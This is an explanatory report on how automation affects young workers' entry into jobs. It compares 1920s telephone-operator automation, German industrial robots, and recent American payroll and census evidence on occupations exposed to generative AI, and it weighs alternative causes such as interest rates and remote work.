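Most of the extra secretarial work appeared in local industries that had not employed secretaries or typists before. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that doctors and lawyers, for example, may have wanted stenographers all along but had been competing with the telephone company for staff. Cheaper telephone service was not the reason for the growth, since AT&T usually raised its rates after a changeover. Dialling also saved less than an hour and a half a year per business telephone. The evidence fits a theory by the economists Daron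 Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which firms find new uses for workers whom automation has made easier to hire.

The adjustment depended on demand, and a new machine did more harm to entrants when it arrived during a recession. In the cities hit hardest by the first years of the Great Depression, young women's employment did fall after a changeover, and it fell more where the slump was deeper. Cities dominated by manufacturing, which mostly employed men, also adjusted less well.

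This case also shows a limit of studies that count jobs by occupation, such as the one by Brynjolfsson and colleagues on young Americans in AI-exposed work. The number of young operators fell much further than employment did in that study, yet young women who could not become operators usually found other work.

### Robots in German industry, 1994–2014

Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, studied 402 German counties using social security records that cover almost all private-sector employees. An industrial robot, in their data, is a machine that works without an operator and that a firm can reprogram for different manual tasks, such as welding, painting or packaging. They had no count of robots by county, so they estimated each county's exposure from its mix of industries:

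exposure of a county = sum over industries of (industry's share of the county's jobs × robots the industry added nationally per 1,000 workers)

A county's exposure is 10 if one-tenth of its jobs are in an industry that added 100 robots per 1,000 workers and no other local industry added any. The average was 4.6, and car-making centres such as Wolfsburg scored far higher. German industries might have bought robots because they were booming, and the boom would hide any job losses. Dauth and colleagues therefore used robot purchases by the same industries in seven other European countries to predict German purchases.

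In Germany, each additional robot was associated with about 1.7 fewer manufacturing jobs and 2 more jobs outside manufacturing in the same county, so total employment barely changed. Almost nine-tenths of the growth outside manufacturing was in services to other businesses, such as information technology, cleaning and security. Acemoglu and Restrepo had used the same approach for the United States and found that robots reduced employment overall, so new jobs do not always make up for those lost.

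The records also show which workers were missing from the factories. The table gives the effect of one more robot per 1,000 workers on manufacturing employment in 2014, as a percentage of its 1994 level. Dauth and colleagues ran the same analysis separately for regions with more and fewer union members.

| Group | All regions | More union members | Fewer union members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbents at their 1994 plant | +0.17 | +0.26 | +0.13 |
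| Incumbents at other factories | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.29 |
| People who started work after 1994 | −0.25 | −0.13 | −0.42 |
| People from other sectors or regions, or without a job in 1994 | −0.14 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| All manufacturing employment | −0.47 | −0.26 | −0.75 |

People who entered the labour market after 1994 account for just over half of the total loss. Incumbents account for about a sixth, because more of them stayed at their plants, which largely offset the number who did not find work at another. The loss came through fewer hires rather than mass layoffs. But under the paper's strictest error calculation, the total effect on manufacturing is not statistically significant, and the effect on entrants is only marginally significant.

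### Incumbents, works councils and apprentices

Factories kept workers mostly by moving them to other occupations within the same plant. These moves accounted for about three-quarters of the extra retention, and on average the new occupations paid better and involved less routine work. Dauth and colleagues also followed 720,562 manufacturing workers aged 22 to 44 in 1994. Over the next 20 years, those in an industry with high robot adoption (26 added robots per 1,000 workers) spent 171 more days at their original plant than those in an industry with low adoption (5.5 per 1,000). The two groups' total earnings hardly differed. Machine operators were the main exception, losing about 41% of one year's pay over the whole period.

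Dauth and colleagues attribute part of this stability to German labour institutions. Works councils, which represent employees inside a firm, take part in decisions about how it organises work and can agree exceptions to an industry's collective agreement to avoid mass layoffs. Firms therefore had reason to retrain workers who would have been costly to dismiss. However, the study uses each region's share of union members in 1993 as a stand-in for all the institutions that strengthen incumbent workers, rather than measuring works councils directly, and the regions may differ in other ways.

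The authors conclude that protecting incumbents shifts the loss onto young people, but their figures support only a narrower claim: in regions with more union members, where protection was stronger, outsiders bore a larger share of a smaller total loss. Incumbents as a group lost almost nothing in these regions, so nearly the whole loss fell on people who had not been in manufacturing in 1994. But the total loss was only a third as large as in regions with fewer members, and young entrants also lost less (0.13% against 0.42%). The estimates are too imprecise to establish that protection caused either the larger share or the smaller loss.

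Young people mostly began their careers in services rather than moving there from factories. Services gained more jobs for entrants than manufacturing lost, though the size of the gain is uncertain. Young people also chose different training. An apprenticeship, which combines paid work with vocational schooling, had been the normal preparation for factory work, and three-quarters of the manufacturing workers in the sample had completed one. In counties with more robots, the share of workers aged 30 or under with an apprenticeship fell and the share with a degree rose. The shift toward degrees was small, about half a percentage point over 20 years in a county with average exposure to robots.

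Dauth and colleagues think the net effect on young people may even have been positive. Their earnings analysis cannot settle this, because it covers only people already in manufacturing in 1994. It leaves out, for example, school-leavers who would have become apprentices at a car plant but took jobs in security instead.

### Automating an occupation and automating a task

Telephone operators did little besides connect local calls, so when a machine took over that task, the telephone company had little other work to offer them. A robot that welds car bodies also takes over one task, but the plant still needs people to maintain equipment, check quality and plan production, so the employer has other work to move staff into. German firms also had two decades to make the change, long enough for much of the reduction in staff to come through retirements, whereas a telephone exchange changed overnight.

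Job protection mattered less than that. It helps explain why German plants kept their staff, and the retention effect was about twice as large where unions were stronger. But the effect was also positive where unions were weaker, which suggests that firms had their own reasons to keep experienced people. American operators had little protection, since company-run unions had replaced their independent ones in the early 1920s. Even with strong protection, the company would have had no work for most of them.

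How new entrants fared depended mainly on whether other work was growing nearby. Secretarial and restaurant jobs grew in most American cities, and business services grew in Germany, but little other work grew in the cities that the Depression hit hardest.

Automating a few tasks can remove an entire entry-level job. Suppose an office has ten clerks, of whom four juniors enter data and six seniors deal with customers. Software that enters the data takes over 40% of the occupation's work but all of the juniors' work. Something similar happened in the telephone industry. Operators still handled long-distance calls, information and emergencies, which required experience. The share of the industry's operators who were white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 fell from 59% in 1930 to 28% in 1940. The industry still employed about 153,000 operators in 1940, but it largely no longer offered entry-level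 work.

### How closely either case resembles AI

Most office occupations look more like the German factory than the telephone exchange. By Eloundou and colleagues' scores, most American workers are in occupations with fewer than half of their tasks exposed to AI. In Entrepreneur's *AI Is Letting Companies Cut Entry-Level Jobs*, MIT economist Frank Nagle expects AI to automate some jobs fully and barely touch others, while a wide group in the middle survives but changes deeply. If so, firms will have other work for their current employees, and new entrants will bear the loss.

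For the juniors themselves, the telephone exchange may be the closer precedent. Kellogg Insight, a publication of Northwestern University's business school, lists data entry, basic analysis and research synthesis as tasks that used to be a graduate's first step. It cites a British Standards Institution poll of 850 business leaders in seven countries, in which 39% said they had already reduced or cut entry-level roles because of AI. Managers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, so the poll is better evidence of their intentions than of AI's effect.

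Both historical cases are most doubtful as guides to where young people will find work instead if AI takes entry-level jobs. The dial telephone threatened one occupation, which employed about 4% of working young white women in 1920, and did not affect typists. Robots threatened factory work but not business services. In both cases, many of the jobs that absorbed young people were office jobs, which AI now affects at the same time as the jobs they might be leaving. Restaurant work remains, as it did for teenagers in the 1930s, but a graduate who takes it has lost more than a teenager who might have been an operator.

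The pace may differ too. Feigenbaum and Gross consider operators a hard test because they expect most automation today to arrive more slowly, giving young people time to choose other training. The change was abrupt within a single city in the 1920s, but AT&T needed almost 60 years to convert its whole network. There were still 340,000 switchboard operators in the 1950s, according to a March 2026 column in Semafor, more than three decades after the company began to automate. Firms can use chatbots without waiting for a city to be rewired. Dario Amodei forecasts losses across the whole country within five years at most, which would leave young people in one city no easier place to look for work.

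Optimists often point to total employment instead. ITIF's *Will AI Really Eliminate Entry-Level Jobs?* (2026), from a think tank that promotes technology policy, describes a bet its author won in June 2025 that unemployment would be below 7.5% and that more than 60% of adults would be working or seeking work. National figures like these can rule out mass unemployment, but they reveal little about who lost a particular kind of job. They would have missed the harm to the telephone operators, who were too few to move a national rate.

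Office work in the 1920s also paid little extra for experience, so a young woman who became a typist instead of an operator gave up little training. Many graduates now, by contrast, learn a profession by doing its simplest tasks. According to Fortune (2026), researchers at the Federal Reserve have proposed taxing profits from automation and subsidizing firms that expand the range of tasks for which they need entry-level staff. American employers in the 1920s found new work for young women without a subsidy, but those in the cities with the deepest slumps in the 1930s did not.

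## American payroll records since 2022: fewer young workers hired in exposed jobs

Generative AI has been in wide use for only four years, whereas economists could follow American telephone operators for ten and German factory workers for twenty. The most detailed evidence of its effect on young Americans comes from the payroll company ADP. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford updated their study of ADP's records to cover the period through June. In the occupations most exposed to AI, firms now employ fewer people aged 22 to 25 because they hire fewer, much as German manufacturers did when they installed robots. It is less clear how much of this AI caused. The gap between exposed and other occupations halves once the researchers account for education, and other economists blame interest rates or remote work.

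### The payroll sample

ADP runs the payroll of American firms that employ over 26 million people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues selected the firms with records in every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and included only their full-time staff under 70, which leaves 3.5 to 5 million people a month. Because the set of firms stays the same, a new client joining ADP is not mistaken for new hiring, but firms that opened or closed during the period are left out. A smaller set of firms, with records back to January 2018, shows how the same occupations fared in the years before ChatGPT.

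ADP assigns each of its 7,000 or so job titles to an occupation. About 30% of the records have no title, and the researchers filled these gaps from the same person's earlier or later titles where they could. They ranked the occupations by Eloundou and colleagues' beta exposure scores and divided them into fifths. Cleaners and construction labourers are in the least exposed fifth, registered nurses and shop assistants in the middle fifth, and software developers and customer service representatives in the most exposed fifth.

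The fifths contain similar numbers of occupations but employ very different numbers of workers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the main results monthly on a public dashboard, reports that the most exposed fifth had 38.3% of the sample's employment in November 2022 and the least exposed had 6.4%. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the total, so even a steep fall in their employment barely changes the overall figures.

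### The 19% shortfall

Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no sign that AI has displaced workers across the economy. But the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 2%, while the number aged 35 to 40 rose by 11%.

Since 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in the rest. If the exposed occupations had kept pace with the others, they would now have 110 young workers for every 100 they had in 2022. They have 89, a shortfall of 19%. The exposed occupations employed 57% of all workers aged 22 to 25 in 2022, so employment for the whole age group fell by about 2%.

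Older workers in the same occupations did not fall behind as a group, so the loss fell on new entrants. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 18 percentage points at ages 22 to 25 and 5 points at ages 26 to 30. Above age 30, it was never more than about 3 points in either direction, and it was not statistically significant at any age above 25.

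Even if AI is the only cause, the 19% shortfall overstates the share of entry-level jobs it has eliminated. Some young people who cannot get an exposed job will take a less exposed one, as young women did when the telephone exchanges stopped hiring them, and this raises the benchmark. If such moves accounted for all the growth in less exposed occupations, the right benchmark would be no growth, and the shortfall would be 11%.

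The study now uses a simpler measure, by which the shortfall was 15% in July 2025 and has since grown to 19%. Earlier versions gave as their main result a relative decline of 13% by July 2025 and 16% by September 2025. Those figures came from regressions that compared occupations inside the same firm, so that a firm's general troubles could not affect the result. The within-firm estimates have since become less stable. In the first version, they put the decline among young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations at about 11%. The same method applied to the improved and extended data gives about 5%, which is not statistically significant. For the second most exposed fifth it gives about 12%, slightly more than before. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept in their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that this sensitivity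 raises legitimate doubts about how much of the pattern is due to AI.

Young women have lost more ground than young men. In the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, employment has shrunk by 4.5% a year among women aged 22 to 25 and by 2.5% among men of the same age, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. But young women also did worse than young men in the least exposed fifth, so the lab attributes most of the AI-related difference to women working more often in exposed occupations. In its sample, 43.8% of women and 32.4% of men work in the most exposed fifth.

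### Fewer hires and no extra dismissals

Brynjolfsson and colleagues examined whether the number of young workers in exposed jobs fell because firms hired fewer of them or because more left. They counted a hire when a worker appeared at a firm where they had not been the month before, and a separation when one disappeared, then divided each twelve-month total by the number of workers at the start. Since 2022 both rates have fallen at all ages and all levels of exposure. Among young workers, the drop in separations was no larger in the least exposed occupations than in the most exposed ones. If firms were replacing their junior staff with software, separations should have risen there. Hiring of young workers, however, fell further in the more exposed occupations after 2022. The researchers found no meaningful change in how many people were turning 26 or switching occupations.

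Because fewer workers are leaving their jobs, hiring has dropped by more than one would infer from the employment figures. Suppose a firm has 100 juniors and normally hires 30 a year to replace the 30 who leave. If only 25 leave one year and the number of juniors still drops to 95, the firm must have hired 20. A 5% fall in junior staff can therefore accompany a one-third cut in hiring, while the juniors already at the firm are safer in their jobs than before.

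American employers hired fewer young workers instead of dismissing existing staff, even though dismissal is cheap in the United States. So they probably valued their staff's experience, as the German plants did even where unions were weak.

A general slowdown could produce part of the same pattern. The economists William Rodgers and Alice Kassens describe a "low hire, low fire" labour market, in which firms keep their staff but recruit few others. Young Americans also suffered from hiring freezes after 2001 and 2008. Exposed occupations more often require a degree, so their workers tend to start at 22 or later, and the number aged 22 to 25 depends heavily on each year's recruitment. Many hospital porters or packers of that age started at 18. A uniform hiring freeze would therefore reduce the number of young workers more in exposed occupations.

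Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the same gap appears in occupations that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, where this difference in starting age matters less. Résumé data on firms that adopted generative AI also point to slower hiring. But Benjamin Hyman and colleagues, who studied unemployment insurance claims in California, found tentative signs of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

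### Automated tasks and unchanged pay

Two occupations can have the same exposure score even if people use AI in them very differently. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore used the Anthropic Economic Index, which divides Claude conversations into automated and collaborative use. For each age group, they ran a single regression that included both kinds of use and the overall amount of use. In occupations one standard deviation higher on automated use, employment growth was 9.8% weaker among 22- to 25-year-olds, 3.6% weaker at ages 26 to 30, and less than 1% weaker above 40. Collaborative use had no significant effect on young workers but was associated with 2.4% stronger growth at ages 41 to 49.

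This is the study's most direct evidence that AI is involved, because there is no obvious reason why interest rates would cause losses to follow the way people use a chatbot. But the evidence comes from one company's users, and Claude classifies their conversations. It is also unclear from the conversations whether a user works in the occupation concerned. For example, a lawyer who has Claude write a spreadsheet formula makes someone else's job look more automated.

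The researchers suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, more easily than tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice. They had a language model score 7,514 job titles on both. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations high in codified knowledge, and experienced workers' employment grew faster in those high in tacit knowledge. But the result on codified knowledge is no longer statistically significant once they control for the share of workers with a degree.

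Firms have not cut pay along with their hiring of young workers. Average base pay followed similar trends in more and less exposed occupations, and the real starting pay of young recruits had no clear relation to exposure. Among people who stayed with the same employer, real base pay grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was true of older workers too. The records leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs such as software. Even so, the pay differences are small compared with the gap of 21 percentage points in employment growth.

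Spanish wage agreements stopped unemployed people from competing for jobs by accepting lower pay. Few American office workers are covered by such agreements, yet their starting pay did not adjust either. Several recent studies suggest that employers may be slow to lower the pay they advertise. If pay stays fixed, a firm that finds juniors less useful will hire fewer of them, and the whole adjustment falls on those it does not hire.

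### Trends before ChatGPT

Young workers' employment in exposed occupations was already moving differently from their employment in less exposed ones before AI could have affected it. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, when office staff could work from home and many others could not work at all, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Relative employment then fell about 30 points. Roughly 13 of those reversed the pandemic gain, and the other 17 took it below its 2018–2019 level.

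Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal should have stopped at the old level, which the exposed occupations reached by about November 2022. The decline continued for more than three years after that. This rebuts the claim that the whole fall is a correction, but not the broader objection of Frank and colleagues, who found that exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT. A slow decline in office hiring could also have continued past the old level.

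When any AI effect began is also uncertain. In a February 2026 update, the researchers found that with their broadest set of controls the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab concludes that other causes probably drove the earlier losses. A later start is more plausible than a sudden change in late 2022, since few employers could have reorganised their recruitment around a chatbot within weeks of its release.

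### Education

The table shows how many percentage points employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell short of growth in the least exposed fifth, after the researchers controlled for other characteristics of the occupations. Controlling for education reduces the estimate most.

| Allowing for | Firms with records since 2018 | Firms with records since 2021 |
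|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

With all three controls, the estimate is no longer statistically significant. The larger of the two estimates is −8.0, with a 95% confidence interval from about −19 to +3, so the data are compatible with both no effect and the full uncorrected gap.

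Occupations that employ many graduates are nearly always more exposed to AI. In the least exposed fifth, graduates make up at most 35% of workers in any occupation. A regression can therefore hardly separate losses due to exposure from losses due to something else that affected graduate jobs, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic. If something else did affect them, the lower estimate, which controls for education, is better. But if AI is good at exactly the work that colleges teach, controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect, and the higher estimate is closer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range.

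In the payroll records, the pattern differs between occupations with few graduates and those with many. Where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, young people's employment grew in the jobs least exposed to AI and fell in the most exposed, which problems specific to graduates cannot explain. Where more than 70% have a degree, young people's employment fell overall, and exposure made little difference. This fits poorly with Dario Amodei's forecast about entry-level white-collar work, because the evidence for an AI effect is clearest among clerks and other office staff without degrees.

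*Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labour movement, raises a similar objection. On an index combining six measures of AI exposure, American graduates aged 22 to 27 score 1.00 and workers of the same age without a degree score −0.61, but unemployment rose by similar amounts in both groups over the last two to three years. If AI were the main cause, it should have risen more among graduates. *AI and Young-adult Jobs*, from the Economic Innovation Group, another think tank, reports that graduates' unemployment did rise more over two years, but considers the unemployment rate alone a poor guide. These comparisons are too sensitive to the choice of years and groups to rule out an effect limited to some occupations.

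### Interest rates and the technology slump

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Expensive credit discourages firms from expanding, and they cut hiring first. Economists at Google offered this explanation for the fall in hiring of young workers soon after the first version of the study came out (Fortune, 2026).

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether interest rates explain the gap, using estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation had responded to earlier rate changes. Construction and other rate-sensitive occupations tend to have little exposure to AI, so allowing for interest rates left the estimate almost unchanged in the sample that goes back to 2018. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked and began to fall. The researchers acknowledge that their estimates of rate sensitivity come from years before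 2020 and mostly capture effects on industries that produce goods, so they may understate how much higher rates affected software firms and other office employers in 2022.

The decline among young workers in exposed jobs hardly changes when all computer occupations are excluded, and it shrinks only slightly when technology firms are excluded. This suggests that a slump confined to technology explains little of the decline. Technology firms did have other reasons to hire less, because they had recruited heavily during the pandemic and a tax change in 2022 stopped them from deducting software development costs immediately.

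Among young workers in the most exposed fifth, employment fell by about 21% in the West and about 7% in the South. When states are grouped by Claude use relative to the size of the workforce, the heaviest-using states had the largest fall, about 19%. An AI effect would produce this pattern, but heavy users of AI tend to live where technology firms cluster, so the regional figures do little to separate the effect of AI from that of changes in the technology industry.

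### Remote work

Remote work is the most serious alternative to AI as an explanation for the fall in hiring of young workers, because it changed the same occupations at almost the same time. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) uses résumé records of 243 million new hires and 407 million online job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. It measures each occupation's exposure to remote work by the share of advertisements in 2021 and 2022 that offered at least one day a week away from the office. The rank correlation between this measure and the AI exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues is 0.77. Software developers and management consultants rank near the top on both measures, and electricians and cleaners rank near the bottom.

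New recruits learn by watching colleagues and asking questions, which is harder when everyone is at home. Lambert and Schindler cite a field study of software engineers in which sitting near teammates increased the feedback they received by 18.3%, with the largest gains for younger staff. Their model treats a junior as an investment. The value of one to the firm is

V = (s + λ × W) ÷ (r + λ + δ)

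Here s is what a junior adds each year, minus their pay and the cost of the time senior staff spend supervising them, and W is the value of a senior employee. Juniors become seniors at rate λ and leave at rate δ, and r is the interest rate.

Suppose a junior adds $2,000 a year, a senior is worth $60,000 to the firm, and the interest rate is 5%. A quarter of juniors become seniors each year and a fifth leave. The junior is then worth (2,000 + 15,000) ÷ 0.5, or $34,000. If remote work slows learning, so that only 15% become seniors each year, the value drops to $27,500. If supervision also takes up another $1,000 of senior time a year, it drops to $25,000. In the model, when juniors and seniors are equally costly to recruit, the junior share of new hires is the junior's value divided by the sum of the two values. That share falls from 36% to 29%, although no machine has taken over any of the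 work. Software that did part of the junior's job would also reduce the share, by lowering what a junior adds each year, so a fall in junior hiring is not enough on its own to tell whether remote work or software is responsible.

Lambert and Schindler compared changes in hiring since 2019 across occupations and firms. When they analyzed AI exposure and remote work separately, an increase of two standard deviations in either one predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they analyzed the two together, the effect of remote work stayed the same, while that of AI shrank sharply and often became statistically insignificant. By their estimate of the remote-work effect, about one in 20 new hires for financial analyst jobs has switched from a junior to a senior person, relative to carpentry. Firms that had offered remote work in 2021 and 2022 also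 hired fewer juniors in the next three years than similar firms that had not.

The timing gives this view some support. Deming (2026), in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, reads Lambert and Schindler's chart as showing that the junior share was already about 5 points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT was released. The share eventually fell 8 to 11 points, so about half of the fall would have come too early for AI to be the cause. Lambert and Schindler describe a dip during the pandemic and a downward break from late 2022, which is more consistent with an effect from AI. NPR's *Remote work -- not AI -- has sidelined recent college graduates, research finds* (2026), a June report on New York Fed research, also gives remote work the larger role. Natalia Emanuel and colleagues estimate that remote work accounts for 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment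 since 2019.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the opposite in payroll data. They copied Lambert and Schindler's specification as closely as they could, but defined juniors by age instead of job seniority. With AI exposure and remote work both in the regression, each standard deviation of AI exposure was associated with a fall of 1.5 points in the junior share by 2025, and remote work with a small rise. But the same regression also gives a significant difference of 0.6 points between more and less exposed occupations in 2018, before generative AI was on the market, so part of the 2025 figure may be ordinary variation.

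The two studies may disagree because they define junior workers differently. Only one definition covers both a 24-year-old hired as an analyst and a 35-year-old retrained as a junior developer. Remote work is also measured better than AI. The job advertisements record what employers offered, while the AI scores record what raters in 2023 thought AI could do, and a regression tends to attribute more of an effect to the better-measured cause. In Lambert and Schindler's simulations, the AI scores would have had to be implausibly poor to explain their result. However, they had no data on firms' actual use of AI, so they could not test it as they had tested remote work. Peter Cappelli, a management scholar who has himself seen offices suffer when senior staff are absent, told Fortune (2026) that he was not convinced because the paper measures both remote work and AI so indirectly.

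Jobs that people cannot do from home provide better evidence than either regression. Bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists have high AI exposure but mostly work on site. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment grew more slowly in exposed occupations whether or not the work could be done remotely, and remote work cannot explain the slowdown in on-site jobs. Most graduate jobs can be done remotely, so it is still unclear whether remote work explains the slowdown there. The cause affects how long the loss will last. If it is remote work, firms can bring teams back to the office or learn to train people at a distance, which is why Lambert and Schindler consider their finding hopeful, but neither remedy would restore a job whose tasks software has taken over.

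### Other measures of young people's jobs

ADP's clients include proportionally more manufacturers, wholesalers and large firms than American employers as a whole, and fewer shops and restaurants. Exposed occupations also make up a larger share of their jobs. Employment in the sample grew by 6.3% over the period, about twice the national rate of 3.1%, probably in part because the sample includes only firms that survived. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the payroll data with the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual household survey. The gap between the most and least exposed young workers in 2022–2024 was 13 points in the payroll data and about 2 points in the survey. The table gives this gap by sector, in percentage points.

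| Sector | ADP payroll data | Household survey |
|---|---|---|
| Professional services, information and finance | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | −10.9 | −4.9 |
| Manufacturing, construction and other goods | −3.7 | +5.7 |
| Leisure and other services | −8.0 | −1.5 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |

The two sources agree in the sector where most of the graduate office jobs in Amodei's forecast would be. They disagree most in schools, hospitals and government, where the survey shows fast growth in exposed jobs for young people. Part of the disagreement comes from a change in how the Census Bureau weights survey answers to account for immigration. Without the weights, the overall gap in the survey roughly doubles, to between 4 and 5 points, still far smaller than the gap in the payroll data. Some young people whom ADP's clients did not hire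 may have found similar work in firms or public bodies outside the sample.

Government employment records support the direction of the finding. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses records that link workers to employers to compare industries in each state by their exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. These records cover far more of the economy than ADP's, but they identify a worker's industry rather than occupation, so a hospital's receptionists and surgeons count as equally exposed. Tucker also dates the drop in hiring to immediately after the release, too early for AI to have plausibly changed most firms' plans.

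### Why unemployment has hardly moved

If firms have cut entry-level office hiring, unemployment among new graduates might be expected to jump. It rose by 1.6 percentage points in the three years to early 2026, according to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. It did not jump further in the summer of 2026. Fairlie and Wu also found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates relative to older graduates or to young people without a degree. They found some sign of higher unemployment among recent graduates in occupations suited to remote work.

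The payroll figures are consistent with such a result. Suppose that of 1,000 people aged 22 to 25, 720 have a job, 40 are unemployed and 240 are studying or otherwise outside the labour force. The unemployment rate is 40 out of 760, or 5.3%. Suppose also that 410 of the jobs are in exposed occupations, the same 57% as in the ADP sample, and that employment then changes as it has since 2022.

| | Before | After |
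|---|---|---|
| Jobs in exposed occupations | 410 | 365 |
| Jobs in other occupations | 310 | 341 |
| All jobs | 720 | 706 |
| Unemployment rate if the other 14 people study or stop looking | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| Unemployment rate if all 14 look for work | 5.3% | 7.1% |

The exposed occupations have lost 45 jobs, but 31 people have found work elsewhere, so only 14 are left without a job. The unemployment rate rises by 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points, depending on what those 14 do next. Surveys have trouble detecting a change at the lower end of that range.

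Fairlie and Wu compared 2026 with the four previous years, reasoning that it might be the first year in which firms used AI widely enough to affect graduates. But the payroll shortfall built up gradually and was already 15% in July 2025. If graduates' chances had been shrinking for two or three years, a summer only slightly worse than the last would not stand out.

Job entry measures hiring more directly than unemployment does. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic used the monthly household survey to follow the same people from month to month and count those who had started a new job. About 2% of 22- to 25-year-olds moved into jobs with no observed exposure to AI each month, and this rate hardly changed. The share moving into the most exposed jobs began to fall behind in 2024 and dropped by about half a percentage point. Workers over 25 showed no such decline. The average fall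 of 14% is only marginally significant, and household surveys often record job changes wrongly. But the survey is a separate source from the payroll data, and both show young workers losing access to exposed jobs. The decline also begins in 2024, the year Stanford's most cautious estimates begin to show a loss.

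## Young Americans in earlier downturns: the same pattern, and how long it lasted

The ADP payroll records begin in 2018, too late to show how young people in exposed jobs fared in earlier recessions, but official statistics go back further. They show that young Americans lost about as much ground in the industries now most exposed to AI during the downturns of 2001 and 2008–09 as they have since 2022. The pattern is therefore not new, although this time it has appeared without a recession. For about ten years, people who began work in past recessions typically earned less than those who started in better times. Much of their recovery came from moving to better employers once firms were hiring again.

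### One exposure ranking, three periods

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, Census Bureau statistics on employment, hires and separations by industry and state. They scored each industry by averaging the AI exposure of the occupations it employed in 2022, and classed the top fifth as exposed. They used the same ranking for three periods: 2000 to early 2004, 2007 to early 2011, and 2022 to the end of 2025. To make the periods comparable, they included only the 21 states with data covering the earliest one.

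Their main measure is a triple difference. They took the change in employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in exposed industries and subtracted the change for the same age group in other industries, which removes anything that affected all young people alike. They then calculated the same difference for workers aged 35 to 44 and subtracted it from the first, which removes anything that affected workers of all ages in exposed industries alike. The result is the extra job loss among young workers in exposed industries.

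In the recent period, exposed industries ended with 87 young workers for every 100 they had at the start, and other industries with 109. Young people's employment in exposed industries fell by 20% relative to other industries. The figures for older workers were 102 and 107, a relative fall of about 5%. Dividing 0.80 by 0.95 gives 0.84, a fall of about 16% for young workers relative to older ones. Meng and Chen express such changes as logarithms, which makes this one −0.178.

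| Log change in employment | 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–09 recession and aftermath | Since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22–24, exposed industries | −0.108 | −0.259 | −0.143 |
| Aged 22–24, other industries | +0.062 | −0.090 | +0.082 |
| Aged 35–44, exposed industries | −0.068 | −0.077 | +0.023 |
| Aged 35–44, other industries | −0.065 | −0.101 | +0.069 |
| Triple difference | −0.168 | −0.193 | −0.178 |

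The three triple differences are close together, each with a standard error of 0.04 to 0.05, although Meng and Chen did not formally test whether they are equal. Generative AI cannot have caused the first two. Industries that rank high for jobs a chatbot could change also cut back on young staff in ordinary recessions. On its own, the 19% payroll shortfall that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence of an AI effect.

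Employment of older workers in exposed industries fell by about 7% in both downturns but has risen by about 2% since 2022, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The rise mostly reflects the state of the economy, so it is weak evidence that AI is replacing juniors and leaving experienced staff in place. Older workers in other industries also lost jobs in the downturns, and their employment grew by about 7% in the recent period, when the whole economy was growing. Compared with them, older workers in exposed industries have done slightly worse since 2022 than in either recession.

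Young people's recent relative loss was as large as in a recession but, unusually, came while employment elsewhere grew. Meng and Chen calculated the same triple difference for 30 three-year windows between 2004 and 2019 that avoided the 2008–09 recession. In the median window, young workers in exposed industries gained slightly on the others (+0.055), and nearly all the results lay between −0.084 and +0.083. The recent figure of −0.178 is far outside that range, so ordinary variation is an unlikely explanation. The possible causes are the same as for the payroll data: AI, higher interest rates, remote work and the end of the technology boom.

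### How the loss came about

In the ADP records, firms hired fewer young people in exposed jobs and did not dismiss more of them. The official statistics are less clear, because the result depends on whether one counts people who start and leave within the same quarter. Suppose a firm begins a quarter with 100 juniors and hires 10. Before the quarter ends, 4 of the new hires and 8 of the original 100 leave, so the firm ends with 98. One can count 10 hires and 12 separations, or leave out the four short jobs and count 6 hires and 8 separations, and the net loss is 2 either way.

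The next table gives both counts for the triple difference. Its totals differ from those in the table above because workers age into or out of the group and because the statistics define employment differently.

| Contribution to the triple difference | 2001 | 2008–09 | Since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hires | +0.028 | +0.119 | −0.046 |
| All separations | −0.257 | −0.264 | −0.191 |
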